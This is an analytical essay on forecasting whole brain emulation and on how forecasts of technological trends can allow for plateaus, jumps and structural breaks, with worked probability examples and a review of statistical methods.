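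The model was probably too optimistic about scanning as well. Its runs take ten years on average to complete a human scan, but they vary so widely that about 10% finish within two years of starting. Scanning a human brain would take one current electron microscope about 190,000 years. Sandberg also expected that, at a random time in the 30 years after 2014, laboratories would move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain. Nobody has yet begun such an effort for a human brain. Ruling out the years that have passed moves the average starting date from 2029 to about 2035.

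MIT's McGovern Institute reports that many neuroscientists think emulation is beyond both current technology and current computing power. The claim about computing power is true of a protein-level emulation and of a cheap emulation at any level, but it is harder to defend for a single emulation at the electrical level.

### Current forecasts

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
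| Survey of neuroscientists, 2024 (median) | Worm: 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, January 2026 | Fly or larval zebrafish: 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | Fly and larval zebrafish: 2029–2034 | No date | A few decades away |

The forecast dates for human emulation are closer together than they look. Schons calls his budgets and dates optimistic, makes them conditional on success with a small animal, and allows for a delay of 20 to 50 years for humans. A 50-year delay would put human emulation in the late 2090s. In the survey, the median neuroscientist gave a 10% chance of human emulation by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. Respondents could not choose a date between 2095 and 2125, so the survey's median is also less precise than it appears.

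The forecasts also concern different achievements. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a model indistinguishable in behaviour from the particular brain it was based on. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and without anyone's memories or personality. A generic emulation is easier to achieve, so its forecast date should be earlier.

Only 7% to 12% of the invited neuroscientists responded to the survey, but the invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts are less likely to have been overrepresented. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* offers little independent support for Schons, because it describes the same review, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote. It adds that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to fill gaps by inference.

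### Will advanced AI come first?

Almost all of these dates are later than current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates forward after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace every human AI researcher, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with essentially no overlap with the dates for emulation.

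An older argument for this order doesn't depend on dates. According to *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, researchers trying to emulate a brain would inevitably learn how brains learn, and somebody would use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI before the emulation was ready. This assumes that emulation requires understanding the brain's learning methods, not just copying its parts. The worm supports that assumption, since a complete wiring map has not been enough to emulate it, even after decades.

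Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, thinks the order is less certain. It argues that if making AI models larger proves too expensive, further progress may depend on ideas from the human brain, so emulation research would be a useful hedge. A lasting slowdown in computing would strengthen this argument. It would also make emulations more expensive, but the early benefits would come from studying brains, which doesn't require a data centre for each one.

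### Could AI researchers remove the bottlenecks?

If AGI arrives first, the dates forecast above may be far too late. Sandberg's model allows decades for neuroscience and doesn't include any growth in researchers' productivity. AI has already reduced the labour of proofreading wiring maps by a large factor, and it could similarly speed up designing experiments and fitting models.

Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry and physics determine how long many of them take. If a 20-year project includes six years of unavoidable waiting for tissue, chemicals and instruments, it will take at least six years no matter how fast the thinking is.

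*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to estimate that minimum, assuming that AGI makes all the intellectual work almost free:

| Step | Time needed | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
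| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

According to the essay, emulation could follow AGI within about six months if everything went right the first time, but would more realistically take more than a year.

Even that seems too fast, because the table leaves out the time needed to build the equipment. The essay's estimate for a human scan is 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in four months would require 48,000 microscopes. Manufacturers make only a few hundred suitable ones a year. That figure of 16,000 also depends on combining the fastest light-sheet microscopes with LICONN's tissue preparation, which nobody has done at the necessary resolution. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, the scan would take about 900,000 microscope-years. An AI that could redesign microscopes might also run the factories that make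 them, but several years seems a more reasonable estimate than one.

Researchers may take even longer to learn the rules by which neurons change. They understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but much less about how its synapses change over hours and days, which allows a brain to learn. The methods that can measure synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapse change. They would have to stimulate huge numbers of laboratory-grown neurons and examine each at a different moment. The essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Simulating synapses molecule by molecule could replace some of the experiments, though with current software each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as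 much.

An emulation that lacked these rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. Slightly wrong rules might act like long-term drug use, leaving the person recognisable but altered in mood, learning and personality. Testing for such changes also takes time, because an error that builds up over months may not appear in a short trial.

If AI solved the neuroscience quickly, scanning would probably determine when an emulation at the electrical level arrived, even though scanning was the last requirement met in only 8% of Sandberg's runs. Hardware would determine the date only if an emulation needed much finer detail, or far more memory, than current estimates suggest.

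Weak demand could also limit brain emulation. At $2 an hour per GPU, an emulation running on 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, its work would cost about 40 times as much as a highly paid professional's, and AI would probably be cheaper than the professional. Companies would have little reason to pay for the first human emulation, so the money would have to come from people who wanted a human mind in particular, for science or for their own survival.

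## How can one forecast allow for both plateaus and jumps?

A forecast date for brain emulation, or any other distant goal, needs a range around it. Part of that range comes from the good and bad years that even a steady trend has. The rest comes from the chance that the trend itself changes, through a plateau or a jump.

### Ordinary error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured ordinary forecast error by testing forecasts on past data. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They then forecast each technology's costs from many different starting years, using only the data that would have been available at the time.

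Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation K. If a cost falls unusually far one year, the next forecast starts from the new level rather than returning to the old trend line, so shocks add up over time.

The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

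K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula needs a small correction when m is small, because K is also an estimate. The first term grows because every future year adds another shock. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, the error in the growth rate adds more variance than the future shocks do. At a horizon of 20 years, the variance is 100K² with five yearly changes and 32K² with 33, so the typical error with the longer record is a little over half as large.

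Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this persistence with a parameter, θ, and a value of 0.63 for all technologies matched the errors well. Measuring the persistence directly gave only about 0.25, so θ may also reflect other departures from the model, such as changes in drift.

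Solar panels show how wide the resulting range can be. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after falling about 10% a year since 1980, with K = 0.15 and m = 33. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15

The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58. With θ = 0.63, the variance rises to 1.07, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.03 on the log scale. Even with more than three decades of data behind the trend, the 95% range runs from about $0.02 to $1.13, and there is a 5% chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

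### What a constant drift leaves out

Noise can push a random walk far below its trend, but the expected growth next year is always the same. A lasting break changes the expected growth, and the forecast reflects this only as new years enter the average and old ones leave it. If growth stops after 20 steady years, then five years later a forecaster who averages over the last 20 years will still predict three-quarters of the old growth rate. Someone who averages over the last five years will predict no growth, but in normal times that forecast is much noisier.

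Farmer and Lafond acknowledge clear breaks in their data but conclude that they are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. Their best evidence is that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the averaging period to 16 years. If growth rates changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

The test favored steady trends, though. It excluded technologies that hadn't improved significantly over their whole record, which removed some of the technologies most likely to have plateaued, along with nuclear power, whose costs rose. Farmer and Lafond also found some evidence that progress more than 11 years ahead was slower than forecast. Their ranges describe improving technologies well, but a forecaster can't assume that a technology will keep improving.

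### Adding a slowdown

The example is again an invented quantity that doubles every two years and is ten doublings, or 20 years, from its goal. This time nobody knows when the trend will break. Each year, if the trend hasn't broken yet, it has a 5% chance of breaking, called the hazard. The break cuts growth to a third, so each later doubling takes six years. The trend can break only once, and the example leaves out ordinary noise for now.

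With a constant hazard, the chance of no break in t years is e^(−0.05t). Over 20 years that is e^(−1), or 37%, and this is the chance that the goal arrives on the trend date. If the break comes after t years, the remaining 20 − t years of progress take three times as long:

arrival = t + 3 × (20 − t) = 60 − 2t

The goal arrives within d years (for d between 20 and 60) if the break comes no earlier than (60 − d)/2:

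chance of arrival within d years = e^(−0.05 × (60 − d)/2)

Setting this to one half gives (60 − d)/2 = ln 2 / 0.05 = 13.9, so the median is 32 years. The average number of years before the break, counting any wait longer than 20 years as 20, is (1 − e^(−1))/0.05 = 12.6, and 60 − 2 × 12.6 gives a mean of 35 years.

The trend date is still the most likely single date, but it is a poor summary of this forecast because the goal has a 63% chance of being reached later and can take up to 60 years.

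### Adding a stop and an escape

Now let the break stop progress completely, and give the stalled technology a 3% annual hazard of escape, after which the old growth rate returns for good. The chance of arriving on the trend date is still 37%. Otherwise the goal is late by exactly the length of the stall, whenever the stall began:

chance of arrival after more than d years = 0.63 × e^(−0.03 × (d − 20))

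The median is 28 years. The average stall lasts 1/0.03 = 33 years, so the mean is 20 + 0.63 × 33 = 41 years. Only 5% of cases take longer than about 105 years.

| Years from now | Break cuts growth to a third | Break stops growth, escape possible | Break stops growth for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 30 | 47% | 53% | 37% |
| 40 | 61% | 65% | 37% |
| 60 | 100% | 81% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 94% | 37% |

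Replacing the slowdown with a complete stop moves the median four years earlier and the mean six years later. The median is earlier because some stalls are short. At a hazard of 3% a year, 26% of them end within ten years and progress returns to full speed, whereas a slowdown is permanent and can add up to 40 years if it starts early. The mean is later because the longest delays come from stalls, whose length has no maximum, while the delay from a slowdown does. Which kind of break is worse therefore depends on whether the forecast is meant to give the most likely decade or the worst plausible case.

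Without any escape, the goal is never reached in 63% of cases, so the median date is "never" and there is no mean. For this reason, forecasters should average the scenarios' probabilities rather than their dates. If the three kinds of break in the table are equally likely, averaging the columns gives a median of 35 years and a 21% chance that the goal is never reached.

### Adding jumps

Escaping a plateau, as described above, restores the old pace but doesn't recover the lost years. A technology can also jump ahead of its trend. At Grace's estimated rate of 0.001 a year, a jump worth more than a century of progress has a 2% chance of happening within 20 years. Even if such a jump would achieve the goal at once, allowing for it brings the mean date forward by only 0.2 years. The possibility hardly changes this forecast unless there is a particular reason to expect such a jump.

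Lasting accelerations matter more. Suppose the trend has a 5% annual hazard of slowing to a third of its pace and another 5% annual hazard of tripling its pace, and only the first change takes effect. The chance of arriving exactly on the trend date falls to e^(−2), or 14%. The other 86% divides equally between early and late arrival, so the median is again 20 years. The mean is nearly 28 years because slowing down adds more time than speeding up saves. If the change comes after ten years, tripling the pace saves 6.7 years, while cutting it to a third adds 20.

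Even if trends often break, someone who extrapolates the trend can therefore get the median right and still be eight years too early on average.

### Where the hazards can come from

The 5% and 3% are invented. Real forecasts need better numbers, and one good starting point is physical headroom. Farmer and Lafond give the example of coal-fired power stations, which turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Even a very large improvement would only double that, so a forecast that needs ten doublings of efficiency must be wrong. Headroom sets the latest date at which a trend can break, but it is much less useful for predicting an earlier break. Processor voltages, for example, stopped falling long before Landauer's limit mattered.

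A forecaster can estimate the rate of jumps from past jumps in similar technologies. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collected performance records for 26 technologies in six markets, including lamps, batteries and computer memory. They modeled progress as a series of steps with flat periods between them. The average wait for the next step was 1.3 years for magnetic storage, 3.6 years for LEDs, 10 years for arc lamps and nearly 20 years for incandescent bulbs. If the chance of a step is constant over time, its hazard rate is one divided by the average wait, or about 5% a year for incandescent bulbs.

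An escape hazard of 3% is pessimistic by that measure, because it implies an average wait of 33 years, longer than for any technology in the study. But Sood and colleagues counted every improvement as a step, however small, and resuming a growth rate is much harder than making one better light bulb. Completed waits also exclude the last wait of any technology that has stalled for good, because that wait never ends. The waits therefore suggest an upper limit for the escape hazard rather than a best estimate.

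They also found that technologies in the same market tend to have similar steps and waits, so a forecaster should first compare a technology with others in its market. Waits were longer and steps smaller when a market had more competing technologies, which is some evidence against assuming that a crowded field will leave a plateau sooner.

The trend's age can also be used to estimate the hazard. Under Lindy's law, the yearly hazard of a break is one divided by the trend's age in years, so it falls as the trend gets older. A 20-year-old trend starts with the same 5% hazard as the example but has a 50% chance of lasting another 20 years, compared with 37% if the hazard stayed at 5%. A method approaching a known limit should have a rising hazard instead.

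*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) describes the same choice in economics. The usual models use a constant hazard, which makes the shortest possible time between breaks the most likely. Koop had earlier proposed a more flexible distribution in which the times between breaks can cluster around a typical length, so the hazard changes with the time since the last break.

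Experts may know about obstacles that haven't yet appeared in the data, but they also have vested interests and copy one another. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts, whose past errors are at least known.

Whatever the source, the hazard is itself uncertain, and this changes the answer. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, describe the yearly chance that a trend continues with a beta distribution. In its simplest use, this works like a count of a years in which similar trends continued and b in which they broke:

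hazard = b / (a + b)

With a = 19 and b = 1, the hazard is 5%. Each further year without a break adds one to a, so the hazard falls slowly, and the chance of 20 more years without a break is 19/39, or 49%. If the hazard were known to be 5%, that chance would be about 36%, counting in whole years. The chance is higher when the hazard is uncertain because the true hazard might be 1% or 10%, and a trend that has lasted is more likely to have had the lower hazard.

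### Statistical methods for breaks

Economists have spent decades on series that change course, and they have developed several kinds of method. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) matches them to different beliefs about how change happens:

| Method | What it does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Chow test | Checks for a break at a date chosen in advance | The forecaster knows what might have caused a break, and when |
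| Bai–Perron method | Estimates the dates of several breaks | Rare, large changes at unknown dates |
| CUSUM test | Adds up forecast errors to see whether they drift in one direction | Something may have changed, in an unknown way |
| Markov switching | Estimates the chance of moving between a few states | The same states keep returning, such as booms and recessions |
| Rolling window | Uses only recent data | Growth may have changed and the forecaster wants to adapt |

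The first three look for breaks that have already happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the same general idea to AI progress. It finds that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. These dates are uncertain. In the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, about a fit of two straight lines to METR's data, one contributor thought the break could safely be moved to anywhere up to about the middle of 2024.

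A forecaster who finds a break should sometimes ignore it. Estimating the new growth rate only from data after the break avoids bias but leaves little data to work with. Using the whole record gives a steadier estimate that is partly out of date, but it forecasts better when the break is small. Boot and Pick (2019) designed a test for this trade-off in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* and applied it to a large set of American economic series. They found that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test suggested. Pick's summary for general readers, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), puts the necessary size at one to three standard deviations, depending on when the break happened.

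Rolling windows involve the same trade-off. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) used the data to choose the window length. This cut the typical forecast error by at least 28% when the series had a break or changed gradually, with almost no loss of accuracy when it was stable. Simulations are a favourable setting, however, and *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory way to choose the window seems to exist. Dropping the data from before a break also removes the evidence that breaks happen. The paper gives the example of the Bank of England, which estimated its models on 30 years of low inflation and so discounted evidence from the 1970s and 1980s.

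A Markov-switching model keeps that evidence. It could describe a technology as either growing or stalled, with a chance each year of switching between the two. If the stalled state has no exit, it represents a hard plateau. *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025) tested such a model on simulated groups of 50 or 100 people, some of whom moved into a second state that they could not leave. The model correctly identified about 70% of the time points in the second state with 25 observations per person, and about 80% with 50. A technology usually has one record, often with only 15 or 20 yearly points, so its state will be harder to identify.

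Pesaran and colleagues also allowed for new breaks after the data end, which a long forecast needs to do. They assumed that the growth rates before and after each break all come from a common distribution, so they could use past breaks to estimate how large the next one might be. Markov switching is the special case in which the series can only return to a fixed list of states. Their forecast averages over every possible number and timing of future breaks, weighted by probability. Even for exactly two breaks in 20 years, there are 190 possible pairs of dates. Their method forecast American Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, especially at long horizons.

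The invented example is a much simpler version of that method. But success on one interest rate is limited evidence. In a larger comparison, Bauwens and colleagues tried 15 models, eight of them with breaks, on 60 economic series and found no consistent winner. Models with breaks usually gave better single-number forecasts, but models without breaks often assigned more probability to what actually happened. Those probabilities matter more to anyone who wants a range of dates, so a break model won't necessarily produce a better range.

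Sood and colleagues provide the closest comparison for technology. They held back the last five years of data for 25 technologies and forecast them with several models, using only each series' own past and that of the others. These are the median errors on a log scale:

| Forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| Steps with flat periods between them | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
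| Exponential | 0.45 |

Assuming no progress was more accurate than both the exponential and the S-curve, but this is weaker evidence for expecting plateaus than it seems. In the detailed results, which also used information such as the number of competitors, the exponential was more accurate than the step model for 12 of the 25 technologies, including LEDs, inkjet printers and fibre optics. The step model gained most on technologies that had stood still, where its error was often zero. Five years is also a short test for a model of growth, so the result is of little use in judging a 20-year forecast.

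A forecaster can also combine several curves and weight each by its past accuracy. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, it compared candidate curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, which prevents a flexible curve from ranking highest just by fitting noise. This works only when the curves already differ within the record, and an exponential and a sigmoid with a distant ceiling do not. The weight on the plateau then has to come from a hazard, which is a judgement about the technology rather than a result of the fit. Tsai and colleagues found no generally accepted best method in their review.

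### Several trends with one cause

Many goals depend on more than one trend, and a single cause can break several trends at once. When processor voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s, clock speeds stalled and gains in energy efficiency slowed. Someone who counted these as separate breaks would overestimate how often computing trends fail.

Suppose that a goal needs three technologies, each with the same 20-year trend and 5% hazard as before. If their breaks are independent, the chance that all three stay on trend is e^(−3), or 5%. If one shared cause is behind every break, it is 37%. The reverse is true if the three are rival methods and any one of them would be enough:

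| Source of the 5% hazard | All three needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Each technology has its own causes | 5% | 75% |
| 2% shared, 3% separate | 11% | 61% |
| Entirely shared | 37% | 37% |

Shared causes make a project with several requirements more likely to succeed on time, but they make a backup method less likely to save a stalled project. In brain imaging, for example, light scattering limits several kinds of microscope, so having many of them offers less protection than you would expect from their number. A backup based on a different physical principle is more useful.

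Almost everything in AI depends on money, so if investment fell, chip factories, data centres and experiments would all slow down at about the same time. A simulation that draws their growth rates separately would give that outcome far too little probability. The simplest correction, shown in the table, splits each hazard into a shared part and a separate part. The split is hard to estimate because a record with few breaks has even fewer that happened together.

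Forecasting methods can share errors too. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from its cumulative production, while the generalised version of Moore's law uses only time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors were highly correlated, even though Wright's law was given future production figures. Agreement between the two methods is therefore little more reassuring than a single forecast. Similarly, the 2024 accelerations in Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons look like two measurements of one event, because both coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

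### Updating after one year

Suppose that a year has passed and the quantity in the example hasn't grown at all. Bayes' rule says how far to change the forecast:

new odds of a break = old odds × (chance of this result after a break / chance of this result on the old trend)

The ratio depends on how noisy the trend is. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had noisier trends, with the noise, K, roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Doubling every two years is a rate of 0.35, so K would be about 0.28. A flat year is then only 1.9 times as likely if growth has fallen to a third of its old rate as if it hasn't changed. Seeing one would raise the probability that growth fell this way at the start of the year from 5% to 9%. On a much smoother trend, with K = 0.1, the same flat year would raise it from 5% to 91%.

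With the noisier trend, the average takes about six years of growth at the lower rate to fall two standard errors below the old average. Persistent good and bad spells would lengthen that time. Ordinary noise is also large compared with the differences between the invented scenarios. With 20 years of data and θ = 0.63, the typical error after another 20 years equals about seven years of progress. A full forecast has to include this error as well as the breaks, which would spread the 37% chance of arriving exactly on the trend date over the surrounding decade or more.

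A year on trend slightly lowers the chance that a break has already happened, from 5% to 3.5% in the noisy case. More importantly, it leaves less distance for a future break to affect. If the forecaster is sure that no break has happened, the median arrival in the slowdown example moves from 32 years after the starting date to 30, and the mean moves earlier by 1.3 years. If a break did happen during that first year, the mean would move later by about 24 years.

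The 95% chance of the mean moving 1.3 years earlier and the 5% chance of it moving 24 years later nearly cancel out. They should, because a forecaster who expects to revise a mean in one direction ought to revise it now. A forecast that allows for slowdowns will therefore move earlier in most years, even if its hazards are exactly right. Several small revisions in the same direction don't prove that the forecast was too cautious, and a single large revision after a real break can undo all of them.
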